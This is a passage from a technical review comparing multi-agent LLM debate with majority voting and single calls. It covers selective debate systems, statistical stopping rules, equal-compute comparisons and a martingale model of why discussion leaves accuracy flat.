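Debate fixed 47 wrong votes. In 31 of them (66%), at least two of the three samples had agreed on the wrong answer, so a system that debates only when all three differ would have missed them. The paper's abstract describes all 31 as unanimous, but its detailed results show that 17 (36% of the 47) were unanimous and 14 were split two to one. No measure of disagreement can identify the unanimous errors, because the samples agree just as fully when a unanimous vote is correct.

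The researchers conclude that disagreement predicts where debate is safe rather than where it is useful, but the counts suggest a simpler explanation. Debate fixed between 25% and 28% of the wrong votes in every row, so disagreement did not affect how often it corrected errors. When all three samples differed, debate changed few right answers to wrong ones, mainly because only 12 of those 74 votes were right to begin with.

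Debating only when all three samples differed raised accuracy to 45.0% for Llama and 50.7% for Ministral. These scores are 1.3 and 1.7 points above the best single method, but the margin of error for each gain includes zero. Hu and colleagues estimated that this approach costs $16.19 per 10,000 questions with Llama, compared with $31.94 for debating every question. They assumed 3.6 calls per question, which appears too low. Every question needs three calls and a quarter of them need seven more, so the average is about 4.75 calls, which would cost about $21 per 10,000 questions.

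They also tried to find the hidden errors by asking Llama for one reason its answer might be wrong, then asking whether to change or keep it. Llama changed its answer on all 127 unanimous questions, including the 66 it had right, so the test can't be used to choose questions. The model may have given way to criticism or may simply have followed the format of the prompt.

### Deciding whether to debate

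A system that starts with a single call and debates a share s of the questions has an average cost of

cost of one call + s × cost of a debate.

In the worked case, debating 20% of the questions would use 500 + 0.2 × 9,900 = 2,480 tokens per question, a quarter of what debating every question would use. Selective debate can also be more accurate, because it avoids some of the debates that would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

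In LASE, a system built by Yoa and colleagues, a leader agent first answers alone. Debate starts if the answer looks uncertain, meaning that its least probable token falls below a set probability or that the probabilities at some token are spread too widely over the alternatives. A second agent then challenges the answer, and the leader revises it. If the revised answer still looks uncertain, another agent offers support, and an expert agent may follow. The leader gives the final answer, so there is no vote. The leader reads one other agent at a time, so the number of messages doesn't grow with the square of the number of agents.

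iMAD, from Fan and colleagues, looks at the wording of the answer as well as its stated confidence. A single agent writes a solution, argues for a plausible alternative, and gives a confidence score for each. A program extracts 41 features from the text, including hedging words, contrasts and readability, and a small neural network uses them to decide whether a debate is likely to help. Fan and colleagues trained the network on two datasets and tested it on six others, so it didn't need labelled questions from each new test.

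Stated confidence alone was a weaker guide, because models are often overconfident. Fan and colleagues tested DOWN, a system that debates when confidence falls below 0.8. On all six tests, DOWN used slightly fewer tokens than iMAD but was less accurate.

In *ARMOR-MAD* (Niu and Zhang, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus first answer independently, then debate for up to three rounds if their answers don't agree enough. A question takes three calls without debate and up to twelve with it. When the researchers replaced the agreement check with stated confidence, accuracy on the hardest problems in MATH fell from 65.5% to 51.5%.

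According to the paper, two agreeing agents out of three are enough to skip the debate, but its results suggest that all three had to agree. The threshold is 0.67, and two thirds falls just below it. On MMLU, the system skipped the debate on 75% of questions and answered 95.3% of those correctly. A vote without debate scored 87.5% on the same test, so it must have been right on roughly 64% of the questions that went to debate. If two agreeing agents were enough, those would be only the questions on which all three gave different answers. At most one agent could be right on each, so a vote would be very unlikely to score 64%.

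The table gives accuracy in percent, with average tokens per question in brackets where the studies report them. LASE's vote used seven samples and iMAD's used five. ARMOR-MAD's vote combined one answer from each model, and its single call used GPT-4o-mini.

| System and test | Single call | Vote | Always debate | Selective debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMAD, MedQA | 76.6 (653) | 77.3 (3,482) | 81.9 (4,034) | 82.0 (1,300) |
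| iMAD, MMLU | 86.8 (764) | 88.2 (3,772) | 89.5 (3,348) | 89.2 (1,010) |
| iMAD, GSM8K | 71.3 (618) | 74.5 (3,622) | 76.4 (3,446) | 84.8 (1,025) |
| LASE with Gemini 2.0 Flash, MATH-500 | 80.0 (700) | 86.4 (5,200) | 74.8 (11,800) | 87.2 (1,100) |
| LASE with GPT-4.1-mini, MATH-500 | 73.0 (1,000) | 73.8 (7,300) | 73.8 (16,100) | 74.2 (1,800) |
| ARMOR-MAD, hardest MATH problems | 43.0 | 50.5 | 63.5 (25,725) | 65.5 (23,070) |
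| ARMOR-MAD, MMLU-Pro | 61.5 | 71.5 | 76.0 (about 20,000) | 81.5 (16,467) |

iMAD used about 70% fewer tokens than a debate on every question, and LASE about 90% fewer. ARMOR-MAD's savings depended on how often its agents agreed. It debated 10.5% of GSM8K questions, which works out to fewer than four calls on average instead of the twelve in a full debate. On the hardest MATH problems it debated 83% and saved only 10% of the tokens.

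iMAD's result on GSM8K shows how skipping debates can raise accuracy. Debating every question fixed 19.1% of the answers and broke 14.0%. iMAD debated about 22% of the questions and still fixed 16.2%, while breaking only 2.7%. But the starting score of 71.3% is surprisingly low for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The same model scored 88.4% in Yoa and colleagues' test on GSM-Symbolic, a variant of GSM8K. Fan and colleagues limited outputs to 512 tokens, which may have cut off some solutions and left the debate with unusually easy errors to fix.

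Some of the LASE results also look odd. GPT-4.1-mini scored 73.0% on MATH-500, which mixes easy and hard problems, but 79.8% on a set containing only the hardest ones. A problem with reading or grading the answers could explain this. With Gemini, LASE beat the seven-sample vote by four answers out of 500 (0.8 points), so the saving in tokens is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

All these systems miss errors when the first answer is confident or unanimous. In Yoa and colleagues' data, 14.5% of the answers in the highest confidence group were wrong. Among the questions it didn't debate, ARMOR-MAD got 8.8% of the hard MATH problems wrong but only 0.6% of the GSM8K questions. Agreement among its three models was a much more reliable sign of a correct answer than agreement among three samples of Llama 3.1 8B, which were wrong on nearly half of their unanimous MuSiQue answers.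 The tests differ in difficulty, so using different models may explain only part of the gap in reliability.

CascadeDebate adds voting panels to a cascade, a system that tries a small model first and passes questions it answers with low confidence to larger ones. With the Llama models, a 1B model answers first. If its confidence is too low, four copies of it with different role instructions answer and vote. Questions still in doubt go to a 3B model, then to four copies of that model, and finally to a person. In the procedure Chang and colleagues define, the copies vote without reading one another's answers, despite the system's name.

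The cascade used 20% to 35% less compute than always running four copies of the 3B model, but 12.8 to 16.7 times as much as one call to the 1B model. It scored 86.4% on medical exam questions, compared with 64.0% for the four 3B copies. Much of this gain probably comes from the person at the end of the cascade, whom the researchers assumed is always right. An ordinary cascade with the same human fallback but no panels scored 68.2%. But with Qwen models, adding panels lowered accuracy on both sets of school science questions by about four points.

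### Deciding when to stop

Once a debate has started, the simplest way to save model calls is to stop when the agents agree, as ReConcile and ARMOR-MAD do. *SELENE* (Verma, Gupta and colleagues) combines selective debate with an evidence-weighted vote to avoid redundant exchanges.

Morandi uses a statistical test instead. After each round, a judge model gives a score s between 0 and 1 for how closely the agents' positions match. The system compares how likely that score would be in a debate that has reached a right answer, f₁(s), with how likely it would be in one that hasn't, f₀(s). It adds up the evidence over the rounds:

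Λ = Σᵣ ln(f₁(sᵣ) / f₀(sᵣ)).

This is Wald's sequential probability ratio test, a standard method for deciding when to stop collecting data. For target error rates of 5% in each direction, the debate stops when Λ reaches 2.94, which indicates that the agents have usefully converged, or −2.94, which indicates that they haven't. In one of Morandi's illustrative settings, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71 to Λ and ends the debate at once. A score of 0.60 adds about 0.9, so the agents continue. If Λ reaches neither limit, the system stops after eight rounds, counting the first answers as a round.

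The test assumes that scores from different rounds are independent, but agents that have read one another's answers tend to produce similar scores from round to round. In simulations, strong correlation between rounds raised the error rates from under 2% to about 7%.

Morandi fitted the two distributions to 40 questions from each test and then tried the method on about 200 others. The agents were the three models from the timing comparison, and Claude Opus 4.6 also served as judge.

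| Test | Method | Accuracy | Calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Vote on first answers | 99.0 | 3 | 10.0 |
| GSM8K | Five rounds | 99.0 | 15 | 42.2 |
| GSM8K | Sequential test | 97.0 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| MMLU | Vote on first answers | 94.4 | 3 | 12.0 |
| MMLU | Five rounds | 93.8 | 15 | 52.5 |
| MMLU | Sequential test | 94.2 | 32.0 | 116.1 |

On GSM8K, the sequential test used 3.7 times fewer calls than the five-round debate and scored two points lower. It stopped at the first answers on 98% of questions, so in practice it was a three-model vote with a judge call added. The two-point difference is probably due to chance, since the ordinary vote on the same kind of first answers scored 99.0%. The ordinary vote also used less compute than the sequential test.

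On MMLU, 99.5% of the debates ran for all eight rounds because the test almost never reached either limit. The judge's average score on the calibration questions was 0.93 when the panel was right and 0.95 when it was wrong, so its scores gave almost no evidence of whether the panel was right. Every round also needed a call to the judge, which brought the total number of calls to more than twice that of the fixed debate.

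Calibrating the test is hard when the panel is this accurate. In 40 debates, a panel that gets 99% of GSM8K questions right would be expected to get fewer than one wrong, which is too few to estimate what wrong debates look like. Calibration can still show in advance that the rule won't save any compute if the two distributions are nearly identical, as they are on MMLU.

In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues use similar past debates to decide when the system should answer. After each round, the system finds the most similar debates in a calibration set and cautiously estimates how often such debates reached the right answer. It answers only if the estimate exceeds a threshold the user chooses. This controls both the compute used and the risk of a wrong answer, and the system can refer the remaining questions to a person.

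### Passing on fewer messages

Developers can also limit how many answers each agent reads. In a sparse debate, each agent sees its own last answer and those of only d others, so the N²Ra term in the total input length becomes N(d + 1)Ra. With eight agents and d = 2, the agents read a total of 24 answers per round instead of 64.

Sparse debate need not reduce accuracy. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (*Hear Both Sides*, 2026) ran full and sparse debates with four agents, using models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over four models and six tests, full debate scored 62.1% and sparse debate scored 63.0%. The single-agent scores also varied by several points between the two sets of runs, so this difference is too small to show that either kind of debate is more accurate.

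When agents always read messages from the same neighbours, they may miss a useful answer and receive three copies of a common one. Nguyen and colleagues therefore built Diversity-Aware Retention, which uses an extra model call before each discussion round to choose which messages to pass on. The filter keeps answers that differ from one another and from the majority. It returns only the numbers of the chosen agents, so it can't alter their messages. Each agent also sees the result of the last vote and a measure of uncertainty for every answer.

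The filter removed between 6% and 32% of the messages. Average accuracy rose by 2 to 10 points over ordinary debate, depending on the model, and was 1 to 6 points higher than with a majority vote. In the researchers' example, two agents gave 117 as the answer to an arithmetic problem and one correctly gave 124. Ordinary debate kept the wrong answer, while filtered debate reached 124. The comparison with voting somewhat favors debate, because the researchers reported the better result of two rounds.

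Filtering out messages increased running time by 3% to 14%, because the agents have to wait for the filter. It may not save tokens either, since the filter has to read every message itself. Using the lengths from the worked case, with four agents and one message removed, the filter reads 1,400 tokens per round and saves the agents 1,200. With eight agents and two messages removed, it reads 2,600 and saves them 4,800.

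## Which method wins when all get the same compute?

Showing that a debate beats a single call proves little, because the debate makes many more calls, and a plain vote over the same number of samples also beats one call. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested both methods on 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Debate raised average accuracy from 80.4% to 84.4%, but the vote raised it to 84.8%, so the four-point gain can't be credited to the discussion.

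### What "the same compute" can mean

An equal-compute comparison gives every method the same allowance of calls, tokens or running time. The choice of measure matters because a debate uses many more input tokens than a vote. In the worked case from the previous section, the debate uses 7,200 input tokens and 2,700 output tokens, while each sample in a vote uses 200 input tokens and 300 output tokens. The table shows how many samples a vote could take with the same compute as that debate.

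| Measure | Samples that match the debate |
|---|---|
| Calls, or output tokens | 9 |
| Estimated processing time | about 10 |
| Price, if output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens | about 12 |
| Input and output tokens, counted equally | about 20 |

The estimate of processing time uses formulas from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They assumed that eight A100 GPUs run Llama 3.1 70B, stored at half a byte per parameter, and handle 16 requests at once. For input tokens, the speed of arithmetic is the limit:

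time per input token = 2 × 70 × 10⁹ / (8 × 1,248 × 10¹²) ≈ 14 microseconds.

When the model generates text, the limit is memory. The GPUs have to load all 35 GB of the model's weights for every new token, although the 16 requests share each load:

time per output token = (35 × 10⁹ / 16) / (8 × 1,555 × 10⁹) ≈ 176 microseconds.

Writing a token therefore takes about 12.5 times as long as reading one, so the debate's extra reading adds little. This ratio depends on how many requests the GPUs handle at once. With 200, reading and writing a token would take the same time, and an equal-compute comparison would give self-consistency about 20 samples instead of 10. The difference may affect compute more than accuracy, since self-consistency stopped improving at around ten samples in Wunderlich and colleagues' tests.

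### Equal numbers of calls

In Ferreira and colleagues' main comparison, three copies of a model each answered three times, and the vote used nine independent samples from the same model. Each test had 100 questions.

| Test | Single call | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

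The vote's lead on CommonsenseQA is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011), but the other differences between debate and voting are small enough to be. Debate had no advantage on harder questions either. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, a single call scored 49.1%, debate 54.3% and the vote 54.9%. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

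*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier studies with similar results. Smit and colleagues (2023) found that debate did not reliably beat self-consistency and was more sensitive to its settings. Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a single agent with a strong prompt came close to the best discussion method. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that debate did not beat self-consistency when both used the same number of responses. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) drew a similar conclusion about debate among copies of one model and recommended panels of different models. Wunderlich and colleagues object that Huang's test covered only grade-school math, with three agents and two rounds, and that other settings might have worked better.

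### Equal running time

Wunderlich and colleagues tested 34 configurations of four methods to find better settings, using up to about 20 times the compute of a single call. The main tests used Llama 3.1 70B and 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. In their version of mixture-of-agents, further layers of model copies combine the proposed answers, and then the last call merges the results. The table shows the best configuration of each method.

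| Method | Best configuration | Calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | one answer | 1 | 64.3 |
| Self-consistency | 10 samples | 10 | 68.7 |
| Debate | 4 agents, each answering twice | 8 | 70.0 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 copies, 4 layers | 16 | 71.4 |

The fourth method, self-refinement, did worse than a single call. In it, one model repeatedly criticizes and revises its own answer.

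Debate led self-consistency by 1.3 points, or 13 questions in 1,000. The 95% margin of error for each score is about three points, so this lead could easily be chance. Even in a test that compares the methods question by question, the lead would be significant only if fewer than about 45 questions had one method right and the other wrong. The true number is probably higher, because in Pavlíček and colleagues' study, a single call and a vote by the same model differed in this way on 8% of the items, which would be 80 in 1,000.

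Mixture-of-agents' 2.7-point lead is more likely to be real, since it would be significant with up to about 190 such questions. But each score in the table is the best of several configurations, so it is probably slightly too high. Wunderlich and colleagues rely on the overall pattern, which was similar on a second set of reasoning tasks and with a smaller model.

Mixture-of-agents also performed well, scoring 70.1% with three proposals and one merging call. The best debate scored about the same but used twice as many calls. This pipeline is much like having a judge choose among three candidates, except that the last call can write a new answer. The study therefore gives little support for removing the judge, even though it favours multi-agent methods.

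The final model does not have to be very capable if the earlier ones are. When the researchers replaced only the final model with Llama 3.1 8B, the largest configuration still scored 69.6%. When they kept the 70B model for the last call and used the 8B model everywhere else, it scored 52.9%. The first result doesn't show that a weak model could do all the merging, because the middle layers had already combined the answers twice.

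Adding agents to a debate helped more than adding rounds. Accuracy rose up to four agents and then fell. Further rounds lowered accuracy with two agents and made no clear difference with more agents. Some other tests showed gains from more rounds, but the best debate always had just two, counting the first answers as a round.

Extra compute helped most on hard questions. The researchers sorted the questions by how often the 70B model had solved them in 20 attempts, then averaged over all configurations that used 15 to 20 times the compute of a single call.

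| How often the model solved the question | Single call | 15 to 20 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| More than 75% of attempts | 94.4 | 96.6 |
| 25% to 75% | 53.0 | 61.5 |
| Less than 25% | 8.4 | 17.4 |

A larger model was a much better use of compute than any of these methods. A single call to the 70B model scored 64.3%, while every configuration of the 8B model scored below 53%, including some that used more compute than that call. Wunderlich and colleagues stored both models at reduced precision, which may have hurt the smaller one more.

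### Equal limits on reading and reasoning

Debate has done worse under fixed token limits. It ranked first in only one of four comparisons in Hu and colleagues' test, which limited the tokens each method could generate. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, limited reading as well. Each agent had a window of W tokens for the question, the other agents' messages and its own reasoning. If the question takes q tokens, each message m and the fixed instructions c, an agent on a panel of n has

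g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c

tokens left for reasoning. Suppose W is 1,200, the question takes 200 tokens, each message takes 300 and the instructions take none. On a panel of three, each agent has 400 tokens left. On a panel of five, the messages don't even fit. In a vote without discussion, every agent has 1,000 tokens, however many there are.

Reading can still pay if the messages are useful enough. Let p be the accuracy an agent would reach with unlimited room, and φ(g) the share of that accuracy it reaches with g tokens. If reading raises p by Δp, debate can beat a vote only when

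Δp × φ(g) > p × (φ(g₀) − φ(g)),

where g₀ is the room an agent has without any messages. For example, suppose p is 80%, and an agent reaches 90% of that accuracy with 400 tokens and 99% with 1,000. The messages then have to raise p by more than 8 points. When Nguyen and colleagues measured Δp for four combinations of model and test, the effects were small, and some were negative.

One study compared voting and debate in 980 settings, using five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, four tests, and various context windows and panel sizes. Voting scored at least as high as debate in 93% of the settings, even though the debaters could revise their answers. It was significantly better in 57% and significantly worse in 0.5%. Its lead was 42 points with a 1,200-token window but less than one point with a 6,000-token window. Most current models can take in far more than 6,000 tokens, so the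 near tie at that size is more relevant to ordinary use.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single call with five multi-agent designs on MuSiQue and a similar test, FRAMES. They limited only the tokens that models used to reason before answering, so the tokens that models read did not count. In the debate design, two agents answered and criticized each other, and a judge call picked the answer. In another design, agents answered independently and a judge picked one of their answers. None of the designs used a majority vote.

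The table shows average accuracy over both tests and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single call | Debate and a judge | Independent answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
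| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single call had the highest average at every limit from 500 tokens up. Its lead over debate was never more than three points, and it shrank to 0.6 at the highest limit. Debate is at a disadvantage at low limits because its calls must share the allowance. At high limits it can use more tokens than a single call, which usually finishes long before it reaches the limit. With 10,000 tokens allowed, the two open models used 2.6 to 3.5 times as many reasoning tokens in a debate as in a single call, yet the debate scored lower on both tests.

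Debate's large lead at 100 tokens comes almost entirely from the two Gemini models. Google's documentation describes their reasoning limit as a guide rather than a strict maximum, so the limits may not have been equal in practice. At higher limits, the clearest exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where debate scored 47.0% with 5,000 tokens and an ordinary single call scored 41.9%. Telling the single agent to compare several interpretations of the question before answering raised its score to 45.5%.

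Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. If agents derive their messages M from a context C, the messages cannot contain more information about the right answer Y than the context does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

An agent that used the whole context perfectly could therefore do at least as well as one that saw only the messages, but real models don't use it perfectly. When the researchers replaced 70% of the tokens in Qwen3's reasoning with random ones, a design that split the problem into successive steps beat the single call. Adding irrelevant sentences did not have this effect.

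The inequality also leaves out errors in reasoning. A math problem usually contains all the information needed to solve it, but models still make mistakes, and voting over several attempts can correct some of them. The argument therefore doesn't show that one long attempt is better than several short ones.

### When a system can decline to decide

Pavlíček and colleagues compared a larger model, repeated calls and a procedure with several roles on fact-checking 300 claims, giving each system the same evidence. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information. They use the term "judge" for a single model that reads the evidence and gives a verdict. Because this model answers the question itself, it corresponds to the single call in other studies.

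In the multi-role procedure, two models separately propose quotations for or against the claim, and a program checks that the quotations are genuine. Another model, the auditor, then assesses each quotation without being told which side it was meant to support. The program derives a verdict from the quotations that pass, or abstains if none do. The models don't discuss the claim with each other, so this isn't a debate in the usual sense.

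The models in the table are versions of Qwen 3.5. A decided verdict is any verdict other than "not enough information", and the researchers counted abstentions as "not enough information".

| System | Right, of 300 | Decided verdicts | Share of these right | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 |
| 27B judge | 156 | 146 | 81% | 3,824 |
| Vote of five by the 9B judge | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 |
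| Multi-role procedure, 9B | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 |
| 9B judge, corrected by the procedure | 195 | – | – | about 21,000 |

The correction in the last row replaced the judge's verdict with the procedure's whenever the procedure reached one. This fixed 16 wrong verdicts and overturned 7 right ones. The vote gained 3.3 points over the single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 6.7), and the correction gained 3.0 (0 to 6.0). These results don't show which of the two is better, but the vote is simpler and used slightly fewer tokens.

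By itself, the procedure got between 153 and 164 claims right, depending on which models filled the roles. The scores were low because it abstained too often. With the 9B model in every role, it abstained on 132 claims, and the single judge got 63 of those right. It also almost never found that evidence conflicted, and it missed all 45 claims for which that was the correct verdict.

The 27B judge did worse than the 9B judge for a similar reason. One claim named two men and said they had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't give the names. The 9B judge accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had, while the 27B judge answered that there was not enough information.

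Such caution helps when the evidence is insufficient. On the 45 claims with insufficient evidence, the 27B judge was right 38 times and the 9B judge 33 times. On the other 255, the 27B judge was right 118 times and the 9B judge 153 times. At these rates, the 27B judge would do better overall only if more than 55% of the claims lacked sufficient evidence. The comparison may also be unfair to the 27B judge, because Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompt with the 9B model and switched off built-in reasoning for both.

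### Tests on stronger models

Most of these experiments used small or older models, and Wunderlich and colleagues tested none with built-in reasoning. Tran and Kiela also ran several versions of Gemini on MuSiQue without a limit on reasoning. Newer versions were more accurate, but a single call was usually still slightly better than the design with successive steps. This comparison did not include debate.

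In Morandi's experiment with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate was no more accurate than a vote over the first answers. The panel already got at least 94% of the questions right without discussion, so debate could not have improved accuracy much on these tests.

Models with built-in reasoning may also be less affected by discussion. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B-think changed 2.2% to 6.1% of its answers, compared with 42% to 90% for models of similar size without built-in reasoning. Agents that rarely change their answers are less likely to be talked out of a right answer, but also less likely to correct a wrong one through discussion. Debate used 1.6 to 1.8 times as many tokens as having each agent review its own answer alone.

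### Why the studies disagree

Debate and self-consistency scored closer to each other than the papers' titles suggest. Debate was 1.3 points ahead in Wunderlich and colleagues' study and 0.3 points behind on MMLU in Ferreira and colleagues' study. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how the researchers counted compute. Reading the other agents' messages adds little to Wunderlich and colleagues' estimate of running time, doesn't count toward Tran and Kiela's limit, and takes up much of the space in Nguyen and colleagues' smaller context windows. The baselines also differ. Tran and Kiela compared debate with a single long attempt, so their results can't show whether debate beats a vote.

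Researchers also differ in how much they tune each method. Wunderlich and colleagues searched many configurations and reported the best, while Ferreira and colleagues fixed the number of answers per agent at three. A search can find a debate configuration that is better or one that scored well by chance.

Technical faults can affect results more than any of these choices. Ferreira and colleagues at first found that debate scored 1.8 points below voting. Some long debates had filled the models' context windows, leaving no room for a final answer, and the scoring program had counted the empty answers as wrong. With larger windows, the gap shrank to 0.06 points.

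A different fault had favoured debate on GPQA. The software had limited some reasoning models to 4,096 tokens instead of 40,960, so single samples often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. Debaters that ran out could adopt an answer that another agent had finished. Correcting the limit turned debate's 3.2-point lead into a 0.6-point deficit. That 3.8-point change is larger than any difference between debate and self-consistency that Wunderlich and colleagues reported for their best configurations.

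## Does the gain come from arguing or from counting votes?

A debate that ends in a vote can beat a single call because the vote combines several answers, and because the discussion may have improved those answers first. Counting the panel's votes before the discussion (round 0) and again after it separates the two effects.

### The vote before and after the discussion

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran this test with five copies of Qwen2.5 7B and with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They tried full debate, sparse debate (where each agent reads only some of the others' answers) and centralised debate (where one agent reads the others' answers and writes the updated response). The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

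| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote on the first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Full debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Full debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Sparse debate, two rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Centralised debate, two rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

Voting on the first answers gained 4.9 points over a single agent for Qwen and 10.4 for Llama. Two rounds of full debate then reduced each model's gain by 3.1 points. Centralised debate did worse than a single agent.

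Qwen's loss comes entirely from one test, a set of 100 arithmetic expressions. The vote scored 99.0% on it and two rounds of full debate scored 76.0%. On the other six tests, debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. Llama's vote stayed ahead of debate on those six, 69.7% to 67.2%. One of the six, which involves choosing the more helpful or less harmful of two responses, is weak evidence about either method because both models scored close to the 50% they would get by guessing.

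The arithmetic result may reflect a technical problem. A single Qwen agent got 81.4% of these questions right, but after two rounds of debate the average agent got only 48.8%. A vote among those agents still scored 76.0%. If the agents had persuaded one another of the same wrong answers, the vote would have failed too, so they must have given different wrong answers or no answer at all. Choi and colleagues limited each response to 512 tokens, which may have cut some off.

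They also found that the program used to extract final answers can change whether voting or debate scores higher. On GSM8K, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7% with their own program. With the method Du and colleagues had used, voting scored 67.0% and debate 75.3%. They told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, which greatly reduced extraction errors. Some of the gains that earlier papers credited to debate may therefore have come from agents writing answers in later rounds that were easier to extract.

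Larger models gave similar results. With Qwen2.5 32B, the vote and two rounds of full debate differed by less than half a point on both GSM8K and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. With three GPT-4 agents, the vote and one round of debate were within a point of each other on all four tests. Debate did best on medical questions when the Qwen 7B agents had different personas, such as doctor and psychologist. Debate scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272.

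### Why counting answers leaves accuracy flat

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which agents influence one another only through the answers they give. Each agent has a count for every possible answer. An agent with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer 60% of the time. (Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these counts as its parameters, then uses them to draw an answer, so the overall chance is still 60%.) After each round, every agent increases each answer's count by the number of agents that gave it, including itself.

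Let S be the total of an agent's counts, p the share on the right answer, n the number of answers it reads, and p̄ the average of p among the agents it reads. The count for the right answer starts at pS and grows by np̄ on average, so the expected new share is

E[p(new)] = (pS + np̄) / (S + n).

If all agents start with the same counts and read the same answers, p̄ equals p and the right side reduces to p. Discussion will then raise an agent's accuracy on some questions and lower it on others, but the average stays the same. This makes p a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The process resembles Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour.

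If five agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, each is right 60% of the time, and a majority vote on their first answers is right 68.3% of the time. One round of debate adds the five first answers to each agent's counts, bringing its total to 10, so its new accuracy depends on how many of those answers were right.

| Right first answers | How often this happens | Each agent's new accuracy | Accuracy of the new vote |
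|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 40% | 31.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60% | 68.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 70% | 83.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 80% | 94.2% |

Averaged over these cases, each agent is still right 60% of the time, but the vote is now right only 66.7% of the time. The agents have all read the same five answers and moved in the same direction, so they are more likely to be right or wrong together. After a second round, the vote falls to 66.2%.

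Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, give a formula for this loss of independence. If the correlation between any two votes is ρ, then N agents are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the example, ρ is 0.05 after one round, so the five agents are worth about 4.2.

Discussion reduces the vote's accuracy more if the agents are easier to sway. With starting counts of 0.6 and 0.4, each agent is again right 60% of the time, but the vote's accuracy falls to 64.6% after one round. In this model, the vote is therefore most accurate before any discussion.

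### Do agents only count answers?

The model predicts that the agents' average accuracy will stay level during a debate. Choi and colleagues tested this on logic questions by running the next round of a sparse debate five times from the same starting point. Average accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +2.3 points, close to the prediction.

The published figures for full debate fit a martingale less well. On the logic questions, the average Qwen agent's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds. The published series also seems to start after the first round of discussion, which leaves out some of the largest changes. On GSM8K, for example, a single Qwen agent scored 87.1%, but the series starts at 77.4%. A martingale doesn't describe these falls, but they aren't evidence that discussion helps either.

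A more basic objection is that agents read explanations as well as answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript in which agents are asked what phase the Moon is in when it sets at noon. Two agents answered waning crescent, two answered full, and one gave the right answer, third quarter, with a confidence of 2 out of 10. After reading the explanations, one of the agents that had answered full switched to third quarter. An agent that only counted answers would have been less likely to choose third quarter than either of the other answers.

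Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, tested whether explanations matter when there are no answers to count. They took debates in which the agents had proposed both right and wrong answers, removed every answer from the explanations, and matched right and wrong explanations in length. They showed one explanation at a time to Qwen3 4B or OLMo 3 7B. On GPQA and a corrected version of MMLU, the models' odds of choosing the right answer were typically at least seven times higher after a right explanation than after a wrong one.

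Counting votes alone can't explain this result. But the result doesn't show that the models can tell good reasoning from bad, because a model that followed any explanation would also move towards the right answer after a correct explanation and away from it after a wrong one. Explanations can therefore change agents' answers without making them more accurate on average.

Models respond differently to debate. Zhao and colleagues found that debate gave no gain over the vote with Qwen2.5 3B, as the counting model predicts, but a lasting gain with Qwen3 4B. Some newer models rarely change their answers. On opinion questions, Qian found that agents in panels including GPT-5.6 models ended with the option they started with in over 90% of comparisons.

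### When agents differ

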